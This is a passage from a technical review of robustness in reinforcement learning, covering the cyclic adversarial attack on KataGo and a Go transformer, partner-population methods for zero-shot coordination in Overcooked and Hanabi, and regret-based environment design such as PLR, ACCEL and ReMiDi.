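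The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, an attacker descended from it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Relative to its victim's training, this attack used more compute than the others. The additional training took nearly three-quarters as much compute as the victim's training, and the total including the original attacker was more than four times as much. These ratios are high mostly because the transformer had trained far less than KataGo. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the repaired programs to beat.

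The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training, and as the network became stronger at Go, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker. The same happened with a smaller convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained in the same way for comparison. The transformer's attacker also beat the convolutional network, so the attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers.

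### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wu has suggested that the networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which works for ordinary groups but fails for large ones. For example, a network might assess a stone by checking whether its neighbours are connected to something safe. In an ordinary chain, this check reaches either the end of the chain or a safe area, but in a ring it could return to where it began, so that each stone is judged safe because the next one is. No one has shown that the networks work this way, but such a rule would explain why closing a ring changes the evaluation so much.

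Tseng and colleagues isolated the effect of the ring in one test. On an 11×11 board, they built a position that Black is winning, but the transformer, at 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was correct. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a similar pair of positions. The activity was much the same until layer 26, where a few channels differed sharply. Training on seeded positions had changed the activity of the same channels. This suggests that the network handles rings through specific internal features, though it does not show what those features compute or why they go wrong.

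The transformer result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. A transformer can use information from the whole board, but it may still learn to judge groups from nearby stones. The weakness could also come from parts that the transformer shared with KataGo, such as the input representation of the board and the output layers. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper network or a different design might do better. They doubt that a few extra layers would help, because the transformer still loses to its attacker on a 13×13 board, where information has less far to travel.

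Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither attacks rings, so few training games include the capture of one and the mistake goes uncorrected. The same thing happens in the rock-paper-scissors example with no scissors, except that here the missing strategy takes dozens of moves to carry out. This would explain why programs from different developers share the weakness and why more self-play does not remove it, but not why programs that have seen thousands of captured rings still fail on a new one. There must also be a flaw in how the networks generalize.

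A third possibility is that the weakness reflects a general feature of deep learning. Image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs chosen to make them fail, though they do not learn by self-play. The evidence from Go cannot distinguish this explanation from the previous one. Telling them apart would require training a strong Go program by another method and attacking it in the same way. Both papers suggest population methods such as PSRO for this purpose, but neither tries them on Go.

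### Whether a large enough collection of attacks would work

Defending against any one attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, a round of defence averaged 31 GPU-days, a tiny fraction of what was used to train KataGo. The victims also kept their defences against old attacks as they learned to counter new ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. There are some signs of progress. Attackers trained against repaired programs tended to win less often at high search levels than the original attacker had against the unrepaired program. The December 2023 attacker also built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which may mean that fewer ways of attacking still worked.

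The difficulty is the compute needed to find the attacks. A round of attack in the same experiment took 568 GPU-days on average. At that rate, finding 1,000 attacks would take about 570,000 GPU-days, nearly 14 times the compute used to train the May 2024 version of KataGo. More efficient methods could reduce this, and Tseng and colleagues recommend research on them. But these methods would also help attackers, who need only one variant that works.

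Researchers do not know how many variants exist. Nearly all the new attacks they found were versions of the cyclic attack. This could mean that a superhuman Go program has few kinds of serious weakness, in which case a solution for rings would remove most of the problem. However, years of training on seeded positions and nine rounds of attack and defence did not cover this one well-understood kind, so covering the unknown kinds could take an enormous number of examples. The gift attack supports this more pessimistic view, since researchers discovered it as soon as they trained an attacker that had not already learned to build rings.

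The answer also depends on what counts as a repair, and Tseng and colleagues propose three standards. A program is *human-robust* if it never makes losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. It has high *training-compute robustness* if attackers that beat it take a lot of compute to train, and high *inference-compute robustness* if it overcomes its weaknesses quickly when it searches more. None of the repaired programs was human-robust. The repairs made some progress by the other two standards, because an attacker outside the nine-round series won almost no games at 4,096 visits. A developer whose users run the program at high search levels and face few determined attackers might reasonably accept that, but not if one attacker published a method that others could follow by hand.

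These experiments show that a repaired Go program's perfect record against a known attacker is poor evidence of how it will do against the next one. They cannot show that covering all the attacks is impossible, since each tested a particular amount of training, or how common such weaknesses are in other games. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues found that their attacks worked only on boards of 11×11 or larger, and not on the small boards where KataGo plays almost perfectly.

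### Networks since May 2024

The same caution applies to *ResTNet*, a later design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, introduced in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). It reduced the average probability of a successful attack by the existing cyclic attacker from 70.44% to 23.91%, a large improvement for a change in architecture alone. But the paper leaves other attack strategies to future research, and the seeded positions and nine-round training had done better against old attackers before new ones beat them.

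KataGo has changed considerably since the May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. By the latest network in the log, its training data had grown by more than a third. If Wu kept seeding games at a similar rate, the program has had more than twice as much training on attack positions as the May 2024 version. In April 2026 the project began generating games with a much larger network trained by an outside group. On 15 September 2026, the project reported that training appeared "fast and healthy" on new transformer models. More data, larger networks or the new architecture might have reduced the cyclic weakness, but Tseng and colleagues' results with a transformer give no reason to assume that the architecture alone would.

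No known published test has matched a newly trained attacker against any of these later networks. KataGo's ratings cannot substitute for such a test because they come from about two million games between its own networks, with no attacker trained to beat any of them. The games are chosen to include a variety of networks so that rock-paper-scissors cycles do not distort the ratings.

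## Experiments with larger partner populations in cooperative games

The Go attackers won by searching for a weakness, which a partner in a cooperative game has no reason to do because both players receive the same score. An unfamiliar partner does harm only through habits that the agent did not encounter in training. Cooperative games are therefore a milder test of coverage than Go, and a varied population should help more. Several researchers have also varied the number of training partners and measured the effect, which the AlphaStar experiments did not do.

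The aim of this work is *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without practice together.

### Overcooked and cross-play

Most of the experiments use a research version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and a game usually lasts 400 steps, about a minute for human players. Different kitchens, called layouts, pose different problems. In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass onions to the other across a counter. Counter Circuit is larger, so the cooks can get into many more arrangements.

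Agents that train together in a cooperative cooking game can settle into a routine. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes self-play agents that used only one pot. When a person filled the other pots, an agent stood idle, waiting for soup from its usual pot.

Researchers can easily measure this weakness with *cross-play*. They run the same training method several times with different random seeds, then pair a cook from one run with a cook from another. If run A produced cooks A1 and A2 and run B produced B1 and B2, the cross-play score is the average of what A1 earns with B2 and what B1 earns with A2. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on Counter Circuit. The agents averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play, a fall from about eight soups a game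 to three.

A good cross-play score can mislead because the partners come from the same method and may share its habits. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, report an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Agents trained with off-belief learning scored 23.8 out of 25 with independently trained agents of the same kind, but 3.8 with 40 agents trained by ordinary self-play methods. It is therefore hard to interpret a result for a partner population without knowing the test partners.

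### Building a population

Population methods for cooperative games first create a set of partners and then train one agent, the cooperator, to earn the highest average score with them. They differ mainly in how they make the partners.

*Fictitious Co-Play* trains several self-play pairs from different seeds and saves copies from the start, middle and end of each run. The cooperator then trains with these copies, so its partners include beginners as well as experts. Another method gives each pair a random extra reward, which might lead one agent in a cooking game to carry plates unusually often.

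Zhao and colleagues instead reward the partners for acting differently from one another. Their method, maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), averages the action probabilities of all n members of the population in state s, π̄(a|s) = (1/n) Σ π_i(a|s), and adds a bonus of −α log π̄(a|s) to the reward for taking action a, where the weight α sets the size of the bonus. If all five members of a population always move left in some state, moving left earns no bonus. If one of them always moves up instead, that member earns a bonus of 1.61α. When the cooperator then trains with the population, it more often meets the partners it does badly with.

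Unusual actions do not necessarily amount to a different strategy. Zhao and colleagues report the population's average entropy, a measure of how evenly its actions are spread, for several values of the bonus weight α. On Counter Circuit it rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.791 at the two largest weights. A cook has six possible actions, so the maximum is ln 6, or about 1.792. Averaged over its members, the population at those two weights chose actions almost uniformly at random.

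*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) makes a similar objection to measures based on the paths that agents take, because two cooks can walk different routes while both only carry onions. PopGen asks a large language model for many descriptions of how someone might play and keeps those that are realistic, relevant and specific. The model then writes a program for each description. Another model watches the program play and judges whether it matches the description, and the first model revises the program until it matches often enough or the attempts run out.

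In Overcooked, the populations made by self-play and Fictitious Co-Play consisted mostly of agents that carried onions, so the cooperators trained with them had little need to do so. When paired with four hand-written test partners, these cooperators never put an onion in a pot. The cooperator trained with PopGen partners divided its work fairly evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, plating and serving. It had the highest average score, although its margin of error overlapped with that of the next-best method. With the test partner it handled worst, it averaged 31 points with a standard deviation of 45 across five training runs, so some runs must have done very badly with at least one partner.

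### Scores and population size

Teiletche and colleagues trained Overcooked cooperators with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct PopGen partners. They used copies to fill every population to eight, so that only the number of distinct partners changed. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose sharply, to as much as 39. Adding a fourth partner raised the average score over all test partners by 34%, and later ones added little.

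A plateau at four is plausible in a game with only a few jobs to share. But the test used only four partners, all scripted, and a population that can handle four behaviours may be far from able to handle the variety of human players.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found no such early limit. They used random extra rewards to create populations of 5 to 75 partners for Counter Circuit, and tested with 25 more partners made the same way. Cross-play scores kept rising as the population grew, though a single cooperator gained less than a group of specialists, each trained for one cluster of similar partners.

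The two results may conflict less than they seem. PopGen's partners differ by design, while random rewards produce many partners of the same kind. Ni and colleagues grouped ten partners on the Large Room layout by how well they worked with one another's partners, and found only three clusters. If a kind of partner appears in 2% of random draws, a population of five has about a 10% chance of including it, and a population of 75 has about a 78% chance. A longer curve may therefore reflect how many draws it takes to find each kind, rather than how many kinds there are. The test partners also came from the same source as the training partners, so even a perfect score would show only that the population covered what that source usually produces.

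The learner can also limit the gain from a larger partner population. In a game used by Ni and colleagues, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number from the letter. There are 24 one-to-one codes, and Bob could work out Alice's as they play because he learns the true number after each of 16 rounds. With a small population of Alices, a single trained Bob did about as well as a method that selects a specialist. As the population grew, the single Bob settled on a compromise and did worse than that method, even though he had met more codes.

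Hui and colleagues report that performance in Hanabi depends strongly on population size, and they propose a way to train larger populations with less memory. Existing methods store a separate network and a separate record of games for each partner. On a machine with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, two of these methods could fit only one partner in the five-player game. The new method, ScaPT, uses one network for the whole population and gives each partner only a small output module. A bonus rewards the modules for choosing different actions in the same situation. Hui and colleagues call the approach "population-size-free", but the designer still has to choose the number of modules.

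The table shows average scores in five-player Hanabi with the 40 self-play agents as test partners. TrajeDi rewards partners for producing different sequences of play. All three methods used the shared network in this comparison.

| Training partners | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

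Each figure comes from four random seeds and has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 to 1.8, so the small changes mean little. Still, ScaPT gained five points between two and five partners and almost nothing between five and eight, and all three methods did worse with 15. All models trained for the same 500 epochs, so each of 15 partners probably supplied about a third as many games as each of five, and the decline does not prove that the extra partners were useless. The scores also levelled off at less than half of the maximum, so training with these populations left much unlearned.

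### Minimum coverage sets

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) use best responses to determine which partners are worth adding. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a *minimum coverage set* if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. An agent that could play every policy in this set, and could tell which one to use, would cooperate as well as possible with any partner.

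In one test game, two players each walk to one of four corners, A to D, and both receive the same reward, shown in the table.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner who always goes to a given corner is to go there too, so the minimum coverage set has four members. Suppose another partner goes to A 55% of the time and to each other corner 15% of the time. Going to A earns 5.5 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 7.3 on average, compared with 5.4 for C or D and 3.3 for B, so A is still the best response. If the population already includes a partner who always goes to A, adding this new partner, or a thousand similar ones, requires no new response.

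When a population of eight contained only two distinct PopGen partners, every cooperator was still unable to cooperate with at least one partner. When Hui and colleagues removed the bonus for behaving differently, the modules soon chose the same action as one another almost every time. Training scores stayed high, but scores with unfamiliar partners fell because the population was effectively one partner repeated.

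Partners who call for the same response can still be useful in training, because the cooperator has to recognise which response a partner needs. A partner who approaches corner A by an unusual route provides evidence, and leads to states, that one who walks there directly does not. A minimum coverage set specifies what an agent must be able to do, but not how many examples a network needs to learn to do it at the right time.

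Finding the set is also hard, since there are infinitely many possible partners. Many existing methods look for partners that do well with their own counterpart and badly with everyone else's. In the corner game, this discourages a partner that goes to C, because it earns 8 with its counterpart but also earns 6 with the agents that go to A and B. Rahman and colleagues show that no fixed weight on the penalty for doing well with other agents works in this game. Their own method, L-BRDiv, only requires each agent to do better with its own partner than any other agent does, and adjusts the weights during training. Unlike the two rival methods, it found all four members of the set.

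In a foraging game with three objects to collect in any order, the set has six policies, one for each order. L-BRDiv found five of them in three of its four runs and four in the remaining one, and the methods it was compared with found fewer. With ten objects there would be about 3.6 million orders. The size of the set also depends on what the agent can observe. In these experiments, the agents learned about their partner only from the reward at the end of an episode. An agent that could see its partner might follow it to each object, and one policy would then work for every order.

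### Missing states in the original Overcooked

Cross-play can fail because the partners have incompatible conventions, or because an agent acts badly in an unfamiliar situation even though it has a good response available. Gessler and colleagues separate these causes with a simple game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. This lights a bulb whose number is even for one animal and odd for the other, whichever button she pressed. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He needs no convention with Alice, yet ten self-play pairs failed in cross-play because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with the Alices from all ten pairs.

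To find out which kind of failure occurs in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play and changed only the states from which games started. At ten points during training, they paired the agents with one another and stored every tenth state of the resulting games. Each agent then continued self-play from states drawn at random from this store. No two agents learned together, so they could not develop a shared convention. The total training was the same as in ordinary self-play.

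| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage caused most of the failures, so many earlier successes in Overcooked may reflect better state coverage rather than skill at coordinating. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. On Coordination Ring it fell only from 118 to 71.

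The added states came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners. The experiment therefore shows that missing states were the cause, but a developer preparing for unfamiliar partners would not have these states.

### A redesigned game in which more states are not enough

In their new version of the game, Gessler and colleagues made communication necessary. Cooks see only the area around them. The game picks a recipe at random, and a sign shows it only to a cook standing near enough. Delivering the wrong soup can cost points. The researchers designed three kinds of layout, each with a simple and a larger version:

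- In Grounded Coordination, a cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the partner, for a small cost.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, they have neither, and a cook shows the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives cross-play scores. *Other-Play* discourages arbitrary codes by shuffling the ingredients' labels during training.

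| Layout | Self-play | Added states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

On the two protocol layouts, the self-play agents earned 145 and 194 with their own partners, so they had learned to exchange the information. They used private codes, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. An onion there might mean "onion soup" to one pair and "tomato soup" to another, and a cook cannot learn which meaning a stranger has in mind by visiting that state more often. Starting self-play from that state may even strengthen the cook's own code, since the partner in those games is a copy that uses the same code.

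Adding states helped most in the simple Demo Cook layout, where cross-play rose from 36 to 112. This is probably because an ingredient in the pot means much the same to every pair, so unfamiliar states cause more of the failures there. Gessler and colleagues say that "mere exhaustive state coverage is insufficient" in the new game. Their agents saw only a sample of states, but conflicting codes would remain a problem even if they had seen every one.

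The results for Fictitious Co-Play are less conclusive. It was the only method with a positive cross-play score on every layout, but its scores were low, even when it played with copies of itself. The researchers used a relatively small population and say that a larger one might help. The experiment doesn't show whether a cooperator trained on hundreds of codes would learn to identify a new one or would settle on a compromise, as the single Bob did.

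### Objects placed before the game starts

Varied partners might also prepare an agent for unfamiliar states that no partner caused. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested an agent in such states by making up to three small changes to an Overcooked kitchen before play began. They could put an onion or a plate on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, all of which can happen in an ordinary game. To attack the agent, they used its own network to estimate which changes would most reduce the probability of its usual actions. One policy controlled both cooks, so the test did not involve an unfamiliar partner.

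One experiment compared plain self-play agents with Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with four partners, each saved at three levels of skill. The attack, which placed objects chosen to disrupt an agent, cut the scores of both kinds on all six layouts and brought self-play agents close to zero on two of them. The Fictitious Co-Play agents held up significantly better but still lost a large part of their score. Objects chosen to disrupt one agent also harmed others more than randomly placed objects did.

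Much of this advantage disappeared when both kinds of agent continued training by self-play for another eight million steps, after an original ten million. The table shows results on two layouts after this extra training, in games of 800 steps. The "varied starts" rows are for self-play agents whose training games began from a mixture of the normal kitchen, five arrangements produced by the attack and five random ones.

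| Layout and training | No added objects | Random objects | Objects chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, self-play | 342 | 88 | 37 |
| Coordination Ring, Fictitious Co-Play | 366 | 235 | 121 |
| Coordination Ring, varied starts | 312 | 240 | 221 |
| Matrix, self-play | 321 | 47 | 11 |
| Matrix, Fictitious Co-Play | 308 | 17 | 1 |
| Matrix, varied starts | 331 | 173 | 106 |

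Fictitious Co-Play agents did clearly better under attack on only two of the six layouts at this stage, possibly because they lost what they had learned from their varied partners once they played only with themselves. Directly varying the starting kitchen protected agents much better than varying their partners did on every layout, which is unsurprising because the training included the same kind of change as the test. Even so, the attack cut the scores of agents trained with varied starts by about two-thirds on Matrix.

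## Experiments with generated environments

Wang and Liu's agents coped best with altered kitchens after training in altered kitchens. Environment generation extends this idea to many more alterations. A program called a *generator* builds each training task, or *level*, from adjustable parameters such as wall positions in a maze or the friction of a floor. In *domain randomization*, the generator picks these parameters at random for every game.

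Early experiments measured how many random levels an agent needs before it plays new ones as well as old ones. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of levels from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Even with 16,000 training levels, the agents did better on those than on new ones. A year later, Cobbe's group tested 16 generated games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. These counts apply to the networks and games of that time, and current simulators can produce a new level each time an agent plays. The test levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so the counts measure how many samples an agent needs to learn what one generator varies, not how well it would do on levels that the generator cannot produce.

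Generalizing across environments can be hard even when they closely resemble one another. In 2021, Dhruv Malik, Yuanzhi Li and Pradeep Ravikumar studied sets of environments that have very similar rules and rewards and share a policy that is optimal in all of them. They proved that learning to do well across such a set can take exponentially many interactions in the worst case, even if each environment is easy to solve by itself and the learner can reset the simulator to any state. A stricter definition of similarity makes the problem tractable. The hard cases are artificial, like those behind the lower bounds on equilibria, so the proof does not show that mazes or kitchens are this hard. But a developer who expects an agent to generalize between similar levels is assuming that the levels are similar in a way that makes generalization tractable.

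### Ranking levels by regret

Random sampling wastes much of the training, because many levels are too easy for a trained agent and others are impossible. Unsupervised environment design, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats the choice of levels as a game between a teacher that picks levels and an agent that tries to solve them. The teacher's payoff is the agent's regret, in the sense of its shortfall on the level:

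Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ),

where θ is the level, π the agent's policy, π*_θ the best policy for that level and U the expected score. If the agent averages 2 points on a level where the best policy earns 6, its regret is 4.

*Prioritized level replay* (PLR), a widely used method, needs no trained teacher. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. In some steps, the generator makes a random level, the agent plays it without learning from it, and the program estimates the agent's regret. If the estimate is high enough, the program stores the level. In the other steps, the agent trains on stored levels, and the program favours those with the highest estimates. As the agent masters a level, its regret on that level falls and a harder level replaces it.

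At a Nash equilibrium of the game between teacher and agent, the agent's policy achieves

min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ),

so no other policy has a smaller regret on its worst level. This is the *minimax-regret* guarantee. If a single policy can play every level perfectly, the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and an agent at equilibrium must solve every solvable level, including those it never trained on. In the terms used earlier, this is distributional robustness over every possible mixture of the generator's levels, with regret as the loss.

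The guarantee has demanding conditions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) notes that the proofs assume a finite set of levels and that training may never reach the equilibrium. The teacher must also use the true regret, which requires the best policy for every level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds that the most an agent can earn on an unsolvable level must not exceed the least it can earn by solving a level. Even a perfect teacher can choose only from the levels that the generator can make.

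### Estimates of regret that pick the wrong levels

Nobody knows the best policy for every level of an interesting game, so practical methods estimate regret from the agent's own play. One common estimate is the agent's best score so far on a level minus the score its network predicts. Another averages the amounts by which play went better than the network predicted. Mead and colleagues point out that both can miss difficult levels. If the agent has never done well on a level, its best score is low, and so is the first estimate. The second estimate is low too, because play on a hard level tends to go worse than predicted.

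Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the estimates in a simulation of a robot that steers to a goal using laser distance readings. They took the best agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved. They then compared each level's estimated regret with its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The first estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. The second correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that PLR would often choose levels the agent had already mastered.

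Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent with nearly exact regret to find out whether the problem was regret itself or the estimates of it. They allowed only solvable levels and ranked them by failure rate. This agent did about as well as their new method, so the problem was probably the estimates. The same ranking worked badly when the generator could also produce unsolvable levels, because those have the highest failure rate.

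Rutherford and colleagues' new method, *sampling for learnability*, ranks levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. By default, the agent plays 5,000 random levels, then trains on a mixture of the 1,000 highest-ranked levels and new random ones. To evaluate the method, they generated 10,000 solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and replayed them so that a few unlucky games would not distort the result. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but the new method did better on each agent's worst levels. With four robots, the established regret methods did no better than random sampling.

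This test measures robustness better than a few hand-designed levels do. Like a test on ordinary games, though, it will probably miss failures on levels the generator rarely produces.

Learnability also gives a solvable level that the agent always fails a score of zero, the same as an impossible level. Mead and colleagues' improved estimate also assigns zero to any level that the agent has never solved. This prevents impossible levels from dominating training, but it also excludes positions that expose a serious weakness if the agent never wins from them. KataGo lost 97% of its games against the cyclic attacker, and a starting position with that failure rate would have a learnability of only 0.03. Such methods can still work if easier intermediate levels lead the agent towards the hard ones.

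### Useful levels become rarer as the design space grows

Jiang's objection to random sampling in large design spaces also applies to PLR, which can only choose among randomly generated levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues add that the search gets harder as the agent improves.

Mead and colleagues give the example of a maze with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the door does not block the route to the goal, so the agent can ignore the key. In the few where it does, the agent needs a different and more difficult plan. If a level were useful only when the door, the key and the goal each landed in one particular cell, about one in 4.8 million (169³) random 13×13 mazes would be useful, and about one in 17.6 billion 51×51 mazes. Real mazes have many useful arrangements, so the true odds are much better, but they still worsen with size if the number of useful cells grows more slowly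 than the maze.

Parker-Holder and colleagues' solution, ACCEL, edits levels that have already proved useful. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high. Training can begin with empty rooms, which gradually turn into complicated mazes. On human-designed mazes, the average success rate of ACCEL agents approached 100%, compared with less than 80% for PLR. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

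ACCEL assumes that small edits change regret only slightly, so a hard level has other hard levels nearby. This assumption can fail for the locked door, because moving it by one cell can turn an easy maze into a hard one. Edits may eventually move the door to that cell, but the nearby mazes don't have high regret to guide the search there.

A generator that learns which levels to build could search more purposefully, but earlier versions generally did worse than PLR. Mead and colleagues attribute this to the generator receiving a single reward after a long series of choices, which makes it hard to identify the choices that made the level difficult. Their method, DEGen, builds each part of the level only when the agent is about to see it and rewards the generator for the part that caused difficulty. They report that it matched or beat PLR-style methods in small environments and did substantially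 better as the environments grew. A learned generator has much the same task as the Go attackers, which needed a lot of compute to find one damaging line of play.

### Regret that no training can remove

Better estimates of regret would make another problem worse. Beukman and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the agent must turn left or right without any clue to where the goal is. It earns 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing earns 0 on average, while a policy that always turned to the correct side would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1 however long it trains. If the generator can also make ordinary mazes, where the reward and therefore the regret is at most 0.9, a teacher that maximises regret will choose only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary one.

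In another of their games, the agent chooses among 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the game shows the answer, the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When the game hides the answer, the rewards are 10 and −10. The agent can then do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 10 × (1/64 − 63/64), or about −9.7, and a regret of about 19.7. On a level that shows the answer, an agent that always pulls the wrong lever has a regret of only 2. The guarantee limits regret to about 19.7 on every level, so an agent can satisfy it while failing every level that shows the answer.

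Beukman and colleagues trained an agent on the lever game using PLR with exact regret. The agent solved about one in 64 levels with hidden answers, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when the game showed the answer. They found a similar result in a simulated robotics task, where some levels required a robot to walk forward and others required an arbitrary action that it had no way of knowing. The table gives the average walking scores after training.

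| Simulated body | PLR with regret | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

The refined method, ReMiDi, trains in stages. The first stage finds a minimax-regret policy in the usual way. The next stage fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could have occurred on the levels chosen so far and lets the teacher choose only among the remaining levels. In the lever game, the first stage teaches the agent to guess when the answer is hidden, and the second teaches it to read the answer when it is visible. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the worst regret on the levels the teacher has not yet chosen.

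The reasoning resembles that behind refinements of Nash equilibrium. An ordinary equilibrium hardly constrains play in off-path states, just as the equilibrium here hardly constrains play on levels that the teacher never picks. The remedy is demanding in both cases. In theory, ReMiDi may need as many stages as there are levels, although Beukman and colleagues used only a few. It also requires determining whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. They could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

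They designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, and say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can do well on all the levels in some benchmarks. Another is that the usual inaccurate estimates of regret do not favour irreducible regret as strongly as exact regret does. Learnability can also favour levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. For example, an agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability score. Rutherford and colleagues' method would still include some ordinary mazes, because it trains partly on new random levels.

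### Measuring coverage directly

Regret does not measure whether a level shows the agent anything new. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) adds a measure of novelty called CENIE. CENIE fits a statistical model to the states the agent has recently visited and the actions it took in them. When the agent tries a new level, CENIE calculates how likely its states and actions there are under this model, and the less likely they are, the more novel it rates the level. PLR or ACCEL then chooses training levels by a weighted combination of novelty and regret.

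They measured coverage directly for a two-legged robot walking over generated terrain, after about a billion training steps. They compressed all the recorded states and actions into a two-dimensional map, divided the map into cells, and calculated the percentage of cells each method reached.

| Method | Without novelty | With novelty |
|---|---|---|
| PLR | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ACCEL | 42.5% | 47.6% |

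Novelty also improved performance. With it, the walking robots did as well or better on all six test terrains, and ACCEL with novelty was the best method overall. In a 51×51 maze, much larger than any in training, novelty raised PLR's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%, about the same as ACCEL's. A simulated car trained with PLR and novelty equalled or beat the best alternative on all 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits.

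The percentages do not show what share of all possible situations the robots met, because the map contains only the data the researchers collected, and compressing it to two dimensions distorts the distances between points. Coverage also failed to predict which method would do best. ACCEL with novelty reached 47.6% of the cells and performed much better than PLR with novelty, which reached 55.3%. Teoh and colleagues observe that ACCEL with novelty increasingly trained on difficult terrain, while plain ACCEL mostly kept to easy and moderate levels. What the robot practised therefore seems to have mattered more than how much of the map it reached, as in the robotics experiment where data covering more states produced worse robots.

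### One agent trained in many kitchens

The strongest result in favour of environment generation comes from Overcooked, the cooking game used in the partner-population experiments. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether training in varied kitchens could replace training with varied partners. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the onions, plates, pots and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens, all with enough reachable equipment to make soup.

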